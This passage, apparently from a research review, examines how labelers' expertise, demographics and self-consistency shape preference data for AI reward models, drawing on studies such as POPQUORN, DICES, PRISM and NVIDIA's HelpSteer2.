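The specialists' work has also changed. OpenAI turns its physicians' feedback into rubrics and other criteria for evaluating responses. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), HealthBench Professional, the successor to HealthBench, has 525 cases, each with its own physician-written criteria. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership, April 2026) reports that the test also uses several levels of physician scoring. Once an expert has written down what a good answer must contain,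 a general labeler or an AI model can apply some of that knowledge, along with any mistakes the expert made, to many responses.

### Knowledge, a common standard, or care

When experts produce better labels, it is probably because they know facts that other labelers don't, learned a common standard in their profession, or take more care, perhaps because the work pays better.

Factual knowledge probably matters most when a response can be fluent and wrong. Mistranslation was the largest source of error points in both language pairs, and a reader who doesn't understand the original can easily miss it. Giving labelers the answer doesn't necessarily make up for this. WMT's Chinese–English labelers had a human translation to compare against, yet their ranking was far from the professionals'. If labelers can't check the original, a correct translation can look wrong to them because it differs from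 the reference. But factual knowledge can't explain much of the teachers' advantage, since most adults who read English know enough to judge whether a short story follows its prompt.

The evidence that professions teach a common standard is mixed. Two groups of translators reached nearly the same rankings using different methods, which suggests they shared an idea of quality. Physicians have years of similar training, yet they disagreed on more than a fifth of HealthBench cases. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts rated medical research tools without reference examples to anchor their scores, which differed by an average of 13.8 points.

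A written standard can supply some of what professional training leaves out. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), experts applied two standards that other people had written for judging sources, and their agreement reached alphas of 0.83 and 0.69. But calibration may not be enough when the judgment is complicated. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts scored conversations for skills such as resolving conflict, and after several rounds of calibration their kappas were only 0.45 to 0.64.

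Care clearly mattered in the story experiment, but higher pay probably wasn't the main reason the teachers took more of it. They earned about $20 an hour, while Karpinska and colleagues set the workers' rate to pay at least $14. Workers earned 20 cents per story, so one who spent 13 seconds on each would have made about $55 an hour. Paying per story rewarded rushing, and Mechanical Turk's approval ratings did little to stop it. Three more teachers, hired through Upwork, also scored the human stories well above GPT-2's, so the original teachers' personal connection to the researchers doesn't explain their better judgment.

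Practice could also explain part of the gap. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, and most workers scored only one or two. Three practice examples made people only slightly better at spotting machine-written text, but nobody has given general labelers the teachers' 400 stories to see whether they would catch up.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving experts and general labelers equal pay, practice and reading time. A random half of each group would receive the relevant facts, such as the correct dosage for a medical question, and a separately chosen random half would receive a detailed written standard. If general labelers caught up only when they had the facts, the experts' advantage would come from knowledge. If the standard alone let them catch up, the developer could train the labelers it already had.

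## What labelers' demographics and values change

Demographic background and values are harder for a developer to test than subject expertise, because on many questions nobody can say which group's answer is correct. Most of the evidence on their effects comes from people rating one text at a time, whereas preference labels compare two responses. If one group is uniformly harsher than another, their preference labels won't differ. Background changes these labels only when groups disagree about which response is better.

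### A sample matched to the US population

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduced POPQUORN, a dataset built with 1,484 people recruited through Prolific. The sample matched the US population in sex, age and race. Different groups rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments, rated the politeness of emails, answered reading comprehension questions, and rewrote emails to sound more polite.

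Pei and Jurgens do not describe training their labelers. They object to the common practice of training labelers until they agree, because it treats every disagreement as a mistake.

The table gives differences in average scores after adjusting for the item and the labelers' other characteristics. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.

| Comparison | Offensiveness, 1 to 5 | Politeness, 1 to 5 | Reading score, 0 to 1 |
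|---|---|---|---|
| Black labelers, compared with Asian | +0.18 | +0.19 | −0.09 |
| White labelers, compared with Asian | −0.10 | +0.06 | −0.06 |
| Women, compared with men | −0.02* | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Graduate degree, compared with high school | +0.05* | −0.14 | +0.06 |
| Aged 60–64, compared with youngest group | +0.31 | +0.25 | 0.00* |

Black labelers gave higher scores than Asian labelers for both offensiveness and politeness, and people aged 60 to 64 gave higher scores than the youngest group for both. These groups may have perceived the texts differently, as Pei and Jurgens suggest, or just used the top of the scale more often, which wouldn't change their choices between two texts.

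The reading gaps concern accuracy, not opinion, and Pei and Jurgens connect them with unequal education and economic opportunity. A project that needs careful readers can test reading directly, which is both fairer and more precise than using race or education as a substitute. (The official answers were not perfect either. Among 50 imperfect matches that the researchers examined, the labelers were right and the official answer was wrong in 8.)

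Pei and Jurgens also compared each group's average offensiveness ratings with scores from an earlier project. The correlation was 0.66 for White labelers and about 0.4 for Black and Asian labelers, which they take as a sign that the earlier labelers were mostly White. Group size could explain much of this gap. Each comment had about nine ratings, and in a sample matched to the US population, roughly six would come from White labelers and one from a Black labeler. With this task's alpha of 0.29, replacing an average of six ratings with a single rating would lower a correlation of 0.66 to about 0.42, even if the two groups held identical views.

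### Comments about the labelers' own group

In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues studied texts in which some labelers had a personal stake. They used 25,500 news comments, about two-thirds of which mentioned African Americans or LGBTQ people. Three pools of US labelers aged 18 to 35 each gave every comment five ratings. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and the control pool was neither.

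The pools hardly differed in how often they called comments toxic. The control pool's odds of doing so were 4% lower than the LGBTQ pool's and 1% lower than the African American pool's, though the 1% difference was not significant. The gaps were larger for threats, where the control pool's odds were 18% lower than the LGBTQ pool's and 29% lower than the African American pool's.

The pools sometimes disagreed completely about a comment, and in both directions. One commenter sarcastically predicted that the media would call a gunman mentally ill instead of a terrorist because he was white. All five control labelers found this toxic, and none of the African American labelers did. Another commenter pointedly noted that a news story had left out that the killer was black and the victims were white. All the African American labelers found this comment toxic, and none of the control labelers did.

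The researchers picked out these extreme cases. Overall, the control pool's average toxicity rating differed from each other pool's by at least one point, on a four-point scale, for about 12% of comments. Some of these gaps must be due to chance. If individual ratings of a comment had a standard deviation of 0.9 points, two pools of five drawn from the same population would differ by at least that much on about 8% of comments. Comparing two random halves of one pool would give a better baseline.

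Still, disagreements like the one over the gunman matter more for preference labels than the average differences in POPQUORN do, because they would change which of two texts a labeler preferred. They would barely show up in each pool's overall averages.

Goyal and colleagues gave all three pools the same preparation. Candidates answered 50 screening questions, saw an explanation whenever they got one wrong, and needed at least 75% accuracy to continue. The researchers left out ambiguous examples about the two identity groups to avoid dictating the answers. Any differences between the pools therefore remained after general training in recognizing toxicity, but the labelers had not been trained on the kind of comment they disagreed about.

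The researchers also trained a model on each pool's ratings. On HateCheck, a public test of hate speech detection, the LGBTQ pool's model did best and the African American pool's did worst. The order was reversed on a test set of news comments, so neither pool's labels were better for every purpose.

### Safety ratings of chatbot conversations

Preference labelers often have to judge whether a chatbot's reply is safe. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues recruited 123 people in the United States, aiming for balance across age and ethnic groups. All judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. They answered 16 safety questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" marked it as unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues describe no training for these labelers. The researchers wanted to record a range of views, and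 they deliberately use the word "diversity" instead of "bias".

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analyzed these ratings together with 990 conversations rated by people in the United States and India. In one conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of 23 Black labelers, 70% rated this unsafe, compared with 36% of 25 White labelers.

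Over the whole dataset, neither race nor gender alone had a clear effect on safety ratings, but some combinations did. East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White labelers of either sex to give a rating other than "safe". Age also had a strong effect, although the paper's text and a figure caption report opposite directions. Some groups were small, with only 10 Indigenous labelers among the 252.

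The team excluded some labelers, including 19 of the 123, for careless work. Homan and colleagues explain that they flagged people who worked at an unusual speed, gave the same answer repeatedly or disagreed with others unusually often, then checked their answers by hand. Flagging disagreement could also have removed people with sincere but rare opinions.

The labelers also differed from Google's in-house safety experts, who write labeling guidelines. The experts' label conflicted with the crowd's majority on 34% of the 350 conversations. In nearly all of these, the experts considered the conversation unsafe and the crowd considered it safe. Labelers trained on the experts' guidelines would probably have agreed with them more often, but ordinary users may well share the crowd's view.

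### What people prefer from chatbots

Toxicity and safety ratings cover only part of what makes people prefer one response to another. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to judge whole responses. They recruited census-matched samples in the United Kingdom and the United States and ran smaller studies in 33 other countries. All participants spoke English, and the full sample was still disproportionately White, Western and educated.

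The researchers asked participants to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes a response good because they wanted people's own views.

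Before the conversations, participants rated how important different qualities were in a language model. They largely agreed about factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness, which had average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about the importance of reflecting their values, which had an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

Participants from different backgrounds also raised somewhat different topics, though every topic attracted a mixture of people. This makes models harder to compare, because a group may rate a model highly for being good at the topics that group raises, even if other groups would have rated the same responses just as highly. Changing who takes part can therefore change a ranking of models through people's tastes, their topics or both. Kirk and colleagues conclude that developers need to consider carefully who supplies their data.

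When many people judge the same responses, researchers can separate differences in labelers' tastes from differences in the topics they judge. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) did this for part of Community Alignment, a Meta dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 labelers in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people judged the same responses to each of 2,582 prompts. Labelers chose the best of four responses and earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education.

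All the labelers went through training, and the researchers used attention tests and audited the labelers' written explanations of their choices. The dataset was meant to record differing preferences, but training is compatible with that aim as long as it teaches people how to do the task without telling them which response to prefer.

In a separate survey, 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries chose between responses written to express different values. Some leaned toward tradition and religion and others toward secular reasoning. Some emphasized self-expression and others economic and physical security. Preferences varied widely within every country, although most people were near the middle. But 21 language models answering in English almost always leaned toward secular and self-expression values. Their answers matched the preferences of only 41%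 of people.

Labelers can only choose from the responses they see. When a model wrote four responses independently, a traditional one appeared only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model for four responses that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. If responses are generated independently, as is usual, a developer could recruit a representative pool of labelers and still learn little about what its more traditional members want. The survey's responses were chosen to contrast, so it is better evidence of how far people's preferences can differ than of how often they would differ over two ordinary responses.

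### A consistent pool with the wrong majority

Suppose a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss," an example from Zhang and colleagues, and labelers choose between a religious reply and a secular one. In this invented population, group X makes up 25% of people, and 90% of its members prefer the secular reply. Group Y makes up the other 75%, and 30% of its members prefer it. The secular reply's overall share is

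$$0.25 \times 0.90 + 0.75 \times 0.30 = 0.45$$

so a majority of the population prefers the religious reply. A developer could hire three different pools:

| Labeler pool | Prefer the secular reply | Two labelers agree | Score gap in favor of secular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group X only | 90% | 82% | 2.20 |
| 80% group X, 20% group Y | 78% | 66% | 1.27 |
| Matched to the population | 45% | 51% | −0.20 |

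The pool with the highest agreement gives the wrong majority by the widest margin.

If the developer has recorded which group each labeler belongs to, it can correct the mixed pool by weighting each group's labels to match its share of the population. The estimate would then depend heavily on whether the few labelers from group Y are typical of their group. Weighting can't help the first pool, which has nobody from group Y. Even the matched pool leads to a single score for each reply, so the religious reply scores higher even for the 45% of people who prefer the other one.

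### Group averages and individual judgments

In the same example, predicting that every member of group Y prefers the religious reply would be wrong 30% of the time. A group difference can be large enough to decide a majority but still predict individual judgments poorly. In POPQUORN, the average offensiveness ratings of Black and White labelers differed by 0.29 points. If ratings within each group had a standard deviation of 1 point, a randomly chosen Black labeler would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen White labeler only about 58% of the time, ignoring ties.

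Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether demographics can predict individual ratings in *Beyond Demographics*. They combined 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people from five datasets, including DICES and parts of POPQUORN, and trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict each person's rating of a text. One version received only the text. Others also received the labeler's age, gender, race and education, an arbitrary identification number, or both. The number let the model connect a labeler with that person's ratings in the training data.

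When the texts were new but the labelers were familiar, demographics improved predictions somewhat. The labelers' identification numbers improved them much more, and adding demographics to those numbers brought no substantial gain. When the labelers were new, demographics barely helped.

Orlikowski and colleagues then examined why demographics had helped with familiar labelers. The gains were concentrated among people whose combination of characteristics was unique in the test data, with no consistent improvement for labelers who shared a profile. The model apparently used unique profiles to identify individuals instead of learning how groups tend to rate.

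The DICES analysis by Homan and colleagues fits this result. A statistical model that accounted for differences between individual labelers and between conversations explained 58.8% of the variation in ratings. Adding demographics and the phase of data collection raised this to only 60.4%.

A labeler's past ratings therefore predict their next rating better than their demographic group does. This may not be because of their values, since past ratings also reflect habits such as avoiding the ends of the scale. The finding may also not hold everywhere. All the labelers were in the United States, and Orlikowski and colleagues cite an earlier study in which demographics improved predictions but labelers' identification numbers did not. They also cite research on labeling sexism in which labelers' attitudes to the subject mattered more than their demographics, which is a good reason to measure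 values directly.

Group averages are still useful. A developer that wants to personalize responses should learn from each user's own choices, but one that trains a single model for millions of people needs to know what the population prefers on average. If groups differ on a question, a badly unbalanced pool of labelers will give the wrong average, even when group membership poorly predicts individual choices.

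### Differences as error or as information

Developers who treat group differences as error can argue that a model needs one policy. If its rules forbid threats, users should get the same protection regardless of who labeled the data. Facts don't depend on the labeler's background. Demographic categories are also crude. Homan and colleagues had to combine four Middle Eastern or North African labelers with three others under "Other". Balancing a pool by such categories leaves out most of the ways people differ, while detailed guidelines can get nearly all labelers to agree. Those who write the guidelines can consult minority groups and include what they learn.

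Researchers who treat the differences as information reply that the people who write a policy have backgrounds too. Goyal and colleagues argue that the targets of abuse are best equipped to recognize it, and that the majority in an average pool of labelers can outvote them. Training everyone to apply one standard would make the labels agree, but some users would still object to that standard, and the developer would have no record of their objections. However, collecting diverse views doesn't settle whose view should prevail when groups conflict. Goyal and colleagues call for more research on this, and acknowledge that members of a marginalized group can also be biased against their own group.

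Which view is right depends on why labelers disagree. Some of those who rated the "lynching tree" conversation as safe may not have known that the phrase refers to racist murders. Telling them would correct a mistake without overriding anyone's values. Others may have understood the phrase and still thought the chatbot's reply was harmless. Training them to answer "unsafe" would replace their judgment with the developer's.

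POPQUORN, DICES, PRISM, Community Alignment and the study by Goyal and colleagues recorded labelers' backgrounds, but none also varied their training. The hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues came closer by varying the instructions, but its groups were too small to reliably detect modest gender differences.

A larger experiment could randomly assign members of each demographic group to one of three conditions: no help, a short explanation of unfamiliar references, or the explanation plus a written safety rule. If the explanation alone closed the gap between groups, the cause would have been missing knowledge. If the gap closed only when labelers also had the rule, they would probably have set aside a real difference of opinion to follow it.

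## Whether labelers agree with themselves

When two labelers choose different responses, they may hold different views, or they may have no settled view and could choose differently tomorrow. One label from each person isn't enough to tell which, but researchers can find out with a test-retest check, in which labelers judge some of the same items again. If labelers repeat their own choices but differ from each other, they hold different views. If they contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, their disagreement is no evidence that their views differ.

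For a choice between two responses, this comparison has a simple form. Suppose one labeler picks response A with probability *p* each time she sees a pair, another picks it with probability *q*, and neither remembers earlier answers. Their average agreement with themselves, minus their agreement with each other, is

$$\frac{p^2+(1-p)^2+q^2+(1-q)^2}{2} - \left[pq+(1-p)(1-q)\right] = (p-q)^2$$

If two labelers judge the same pair of responses repeatedly and independently, each has some probability of choosing the first response, *p* for one labeler and *q* for the other. When both probabilities are 0.9, the labelers repeat their own choices 82% of the time and agree with each other equally often. If *q* is 0.3 instead, they repeat their own choices 70% of the time on average but agree with each other only 34% of the time. Their agreement with each other can't exceed their average self-agreement,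 so unsteady judgment limits how much two people can agree. According to *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020), low self-agreement also reduces accuracy, but repeating items takes time and money, and the extra work can make people more careless.

Labelers can agree closely with their own earlier scores even when they disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), labelers scored the similarity of two AI responses on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a long delay, with the order reversed, every new score was within one point of the old one. Agreement between labelers was much lower, with an alpha of 0.33 for similarity of meaning. The one-point margin is a loose test, since two random scores would meet it 52% of the time, but these labelers probably did hold different standards.

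Low self-agreement can come from learning as well as from unstable judgment. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two labelers rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Their new scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, but only at 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier scores. This would be very unlikely if their standards had stayed fixed, so both had probably moved toward a shared standard.

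### One greeting, three scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses on a slider. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (most harmful).

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. One PRISM participant gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same reply to "Hello", which was "Hi there! How can I help you today?"

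The researchers connect such cases with long-standing survey research. In 1964, Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated, which suggested that many had no real opinion but answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues divided preference data into four categories and sorted 44 inconsistent PRISM pairs into them. The prompt, response and model were identical within each pair.

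| Category | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | The reply to "Hello" | 25 (57%) |
| Opinion formed on the spot | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 (32%) |
| Fault in the measurement | A response that only repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 | 4 (9%) |
| Genuine preference, not yet settled | A response agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | 1 (2%) |

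The neutral answer about Kanye West could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the labeler had in mind at the time. A written rule on when a chatbot should take sides might make such judgments more consistent, though no rule would give a labeler a real preference about a greeting.

These percentages describe only pairs that the researchers had selected for being inconsistent, so they do not mean that 57% of PRISM's ratings express no opinion. Stable preferences could not appear in the table, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how common each category is among consistent ratings. They also relied on their own judgment to sort the pairs. They put all 18 pairs with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, under "no real opinion" because they could think of no preference that would explain the scores.

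### Were the items really repeated?

Similar prompts can have different responses. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, only 65 had identical responses. In the other 71, people gave different scores to different responses, as PRISM asked them to.

A later check in the same paper makes this problem look larger. Using the same similarity threshold, Ghafouri and colleagues count 43,933 PRISM pairs instead of 683, and find 55% of them inconsistent. Most of these pairs are probably different models' answers to the same message, because PRISM has 8,011 conversations with up to four answers to each opening message, which would give up to about 48,000 such pairs. They also report that the typical PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs, which seems to come from this larger set.

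Even the 44 identical pairs may not show people changing their minds over time. After the opening turn, PRISM showed participants two responses from the same model together, and a model can write the same response twice. One pair, scored 100 and 50, was a reply to a participant's thanks for advice on "better investing your money". The participant is unlikely to have had exactly the same exchange twice. If the two copies appeared together, the scores may only show how someone handled two sliders for the same text. Several published examples include a score of exactly 50, which an untouched slider might record if it started in the middle. Kirk and colleagues, who created PRISM, acknowledge that scoring on a slider adds some noise to each person's ratings.

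The PluriHarms result has a different problem because Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts on the same subject with different levels of harm. Only seven pairs of prompts were similar enough for the reanalysis, and Ghafouri and colleagues considered just three of them equivalent. In the other four, they expected one prompt to get a higher score. For example, they expected people to find a question about how a school records grades less harmful than one about which personal details it keeps. By their classification, 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs of scores differed in the expected direction, so those labelers may simply have been responding to differences between the prompts.

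The three equivalent pairs are a better test. In these pairs, 16.7% of people's scores differed by more than 30 points. Two prompts asked how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems, and one person scored them 100 and 0. The average score was 80 for one wording and 65 for the other, so part of the difference was shared across people and averaging would not remove it. Two prompts about finding weaknesses in software produced large differences for 22% of people, but the average scores were almost the same, at 48 and 49, so those differences mostly canceled out. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and others might reasonably think the reactor prompts differed in more than wording.

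Consistency in scores is also different from consistency in choices. A labeler who scores every response 20 points lower on another day counts as inconsistent but still prefers the same responses. If the scores for two responses change from 52 and 48 to 48 and 52, the preference has reversed, although each score moved by only 4 points, far less than 15.

### Can a developer predict who will be inconsistent?

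Ghafouri and colleagues also used another measure to test whether inconsistency depended on who the labelers were. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy, and compared how much a person's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. A ratio near 1 meant that the person's scores varied about as much within a theme as across random prompts.

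Labelers' demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in this ratio. The traits included age, gender, race, education, politics, religion, and measures of values and empathy. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that neither a few bad labelers nor particular demographic groups are responsible for the problem, and that a developer can't solve it through simple screening by traits. They add that small effects remain possible.

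This doesn't rule out screening people by how they label, for example with repeated items. The analysis covered only 97 people, and stable differences between them made up only about 11% of the variation left after accounting for their traits. Most of that variation came from the themes or from how particular people responded to particular themes. The ratio is also a questionable measure of inconsistency, because prompts on one theme can range from harmless to dangerous, and a labeler who carefully tells them apart can get a high ratio.

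Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether removing the more inconsistent labelers changes the majority harm judgment. They repeatedly drew groups of five labelers and counted a score above 50 as a vote for "harmful". Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the majority for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. They report that removing the more inconsistent labelers changed the majority for 18.6% of prompts, but that figure appears to combine the two results.

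The more consistent half also gave harm scores averaging 13 points higher, so removing the other half may have changed the majority by leaving stricter labelers, whether or not they judged better. Removing a random half would show how many changes to expect by chance. Nobody has shown that removing the less consistent labelers, or giving their labels less weight, improves a reward model, and Ghafouri and colleagues call this an open question.

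### Choices repeated after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) directly tested whether people repeat their choices in a small experiment. Participants compared two responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history. The same model wrote both responses, but it had access to personal information about the user for only one. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices.

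| Original answer | Chose the same side again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

If ties weren't possible, people who went against their usual preference one time in five would agree with themselves 68% of the time, since 0.80² + 0.20² = 0.68. But the scale included "about the same", so some of the 24 changed answers may have involved ties rather than reversals.

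Strong preferences were more stable than weak ones, as expected, but the 15-point gap has a standard error of about 11 points, which doesn't account for all the answers coming from only ten people. The researchers still considered the "slightly better" labels too inconsistent to use, and built and tested their model with only the 291 "much better" ones. The repeat test also had a larger share of strong preferences than the full dataset. With the full dataset's mix, overall self-agreement would have been about 65%.

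People in the memory experiment agreed with themselves less often than InstructGPT's main team agreed with one another (72.6%), but the two groups judged different responses. A developer has to measure both kinds of agreement on the same items to learn how much labelers really disagree with one another. This wasn't possible in the experiment because each person judged responses based on their own life.

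Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) also used people's consistency with themselves as a baseline in *PRISM-X*. They brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years and had GPT-4o imitate each of them, using a profile from the original study. GPT-4o's individual judgments fell far short of the baseline. People's choices therefore seem to contain stable preferences that the model couldn't work out from what they had said about themselves.

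### Adding repeats to a labeling project

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each labeler's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They also suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, but that is too few to judge individuals on close comparisons. If a labeler's true self-agreement were 68%, 20 repeats would give a standard error of about 10 points, so the result could easily look like guessing. A hundred repeats would reduce the error to about 5 points.

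The developer should also swap the positions of the two responses. Otherwise, somebody who always clicks on the left would look perfectly consistent.

Having labelers label the same items twice could also show whether training makes them more consistent, as it did most of Cushing Weigle's essay graders. If it does, more of the remaining disagreement between labelers would reflect real differences between them. None of the preference studies here compared labelers' self-agreement before and after training.

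### Rereading and agreement

How people read may also be a clue to unsteady judgment. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recruited 300 people to judge 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, with three people per pair. The researchers recorded what people read, and in what order, by blurring the text until the mouse moved over it.

Labelers went back to the prompt or a response in 54% of trials, and did so more often when they agreed with other labelers. Going back and forth between the two responses and reading more slowly were both associated with disagreement. Labelers who disagreed took an average of 338 milliseconds per word, compared with 315 for those who agreed. Overall agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.25.

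The researchers suggest that rereading reflects careful review and that going back and forth reflects indecision. But they didn't assign anyone to reread, so the experiment can't show that rereading improves judgment. Labelers most often reread the response they ended up choosing, and 74% of those who reread anything returned to it last. Many may have been confirming a decision they had already made, in which case rereading would be a sign of an easy choice. The blurred text also made reading less natural, and some people in a pilot study complained that it slowed them down.

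A developer could test whether rereading makes labelers more consistent by requiring it for a random half of comparisons, then giving the same labelers some comparisons from both halves again a few days later. If rereading helps, labelers should make the same choice again more often in the half where it was required.

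## Whether more reliable labels make better reward models

Developers want reliable labels because they expect them to produce a better reward model. To check this, researchers train reward models on different versions of the labels and test them on the same benchmark. A typical benchmark item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one, and the reward model passes if it scores the better response higher. Removing random errors from the labels should raise the model's benchmark score, but teaching labelers to share a bias should not, unless the benchmark has the same bias.

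### NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets

In NVIDIA's first HelpSteer dataset, one labeler rated each response. HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 prompts with two responses each, and three to five labelers rated every response on five qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3-70B reward models scored above 80% on difficult chat comparisons after training on HelpSteer2, but no more than 60% after training on the first HelpSteer or on Anthropic's data. The two HelpSteer datasets differ in more than the number of labelers, so the extra labels may not explain the whole gain.

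The HelpSteer2 project also collected direct comparisons, which became HelpSteer2-Preference. Scale AI supplied the labelers, again three to five per item. After rating both responses, each labeler chose one of six options, from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better), and wrote a justification for the choice. Labelers could not rate the responses as equal, but they could reject both as too bad to compare.

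The guidelines ranked four criteria: following instructions, correctness, formatting and clarity. Labelers were to search the internet when unsure of a fact, and to prefer the shorter response if the two were otherwise equal.

NVIDIA then removed labels and whole comparisons in three steps:

1. It kept only the three most similar labels for each comparison.
2. It dropped the comparison if those three labels were more than two points apart, which removed 10% of comparisons.
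3. It averaged the three labels, rounded the result, and dropped the comparison if the result was zero. This applied to 22% of comparisons.

These steps left 7,118 comparisons. Weighted kappa was 0.489 for the raw labels, 0.843 after the second step and 0.878 after the third.

### Agreement after disagreements are removed

Removing disagreements raises agreement whatever the quality of the labels, as with Dsouza and Kovatchev's filtered pairs. The same problem affects the final kappa, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of good reliability. If five people toss coins to choose between two responses, at least three must choose the same one, so keeping the three most similar labels always gives perfect agreement.

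NVIDIA's scale has six options, so the effect is weaker, but it is still large. Suppose three labelers pick one of the six at random for every comparison, and a researcher applies NVIDIA's rules to the results:

| | NVIDIA's labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa before removal | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| Comparisons that pass the two-point rule | 90% | 28% |
| Kappa after the two-point rule | 0.84 | 0.83 |
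| Kappa after dropping averages of zero | 0.88 | 0.86 |

(The calculation uses the recorded scores, which jump from −1 to 1. If the six options were evenly spaced, the random labels would reach 0.76 and 0.77.)

The first two rows contain the evidence that NVIDIA's labels were clearly not random. The raw kappa of 0.49 is the best estimate of how well two of these labelers agreed. A developer who hires similar people to label each new comparison once should expect reliability close to that. The filtered kappa measures only the agreement among labels that remained after filtering.

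### What removal did for the reward model

Filtering could still have made the data more useful. Wang and colleagues tested this on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning.

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| All three steps | 93.7 |
| Without the two-point rule | 92.7 |
| Without the two-point rule, and using every label instead of the closest three | 92.3 |

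Filtering therefore seems to have helped a little. But the differences are small, and for each model the researchers reported the saved version that scored highest on RewardBench itself. When they removed 42 training prompts that partly overlapped with the benchmark's, the score fell by 0.4, the same drop as between the last two rows of the table.

OpenAI found no benefit from filtering in its 2020 summary project, which usually had one label per comparison. NVIDIA could see where labelers disagreed because it paid for three to five labels per comparison. Its experiment doesn't show whether spending the same money on single labels for many more prompts would have produced a better reward model.

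NVIDIA also improved the reward model by using more of what each label contained. Instead of reducing each graded choice to A or B, Wang and colleagues multiplied the loss for each comparison by the strength of the preference, *m*, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better":

$$\text{loss} = -m \log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

Giving close comparisons less weight raised the RewardBench score of models trained from scratch from 91.5 to 92.7, a slightly larger gain than the two-point rule had produced. Labelers make more mistakes on close comparisons, so the lower weight also reduces the effect of their errors.

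The written justifications were less useful for training. A model that learned to write a justification before choosing scored 88.1 at best, while one that learned only the choice scored 90.0. Writing them may still have made labelers more careful, but NVIDIA didn't compare these labelers with others who wrote no justifications.

### The benchmark has labelers too

On the difficult chat comparisons in RewardBench, NVIDIA's best model scored within about 2 points of a leading rival where people had supplied the correct answers, but trailed it by 11 to 19 points where GPT-4 had supplied them. Wang and colleagues suspect that the rival was trained partly on GPT-4's choices.

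A wider comparison shows how much the choice of benchmark can matter. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained one reward model on each of about 40 public datasets and tested them all on seven benchmarks. These are four of the results:

| Training data | Average of seven benchmarks | Predicting votes on Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, labeled by GPT-4 | 68.8 | 64.4 |
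| HelpSteer3 | 68.2 | 65.5 |
| HelpSteer2 | 63.6 | 61.5 |
| Chatbot Arena, 100,000 votes | 61.7 | 69.4 |

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, vote between two models' answers without training in how to judge them. A reward model trained on their votes did poorly on average but predicted other visitors' votes better than models trained on the other datasets. Some of this advantage may come from similar prompts, but a developer who wants to predict the public's choices could reasonably prefer these labels to carefully checked ones.

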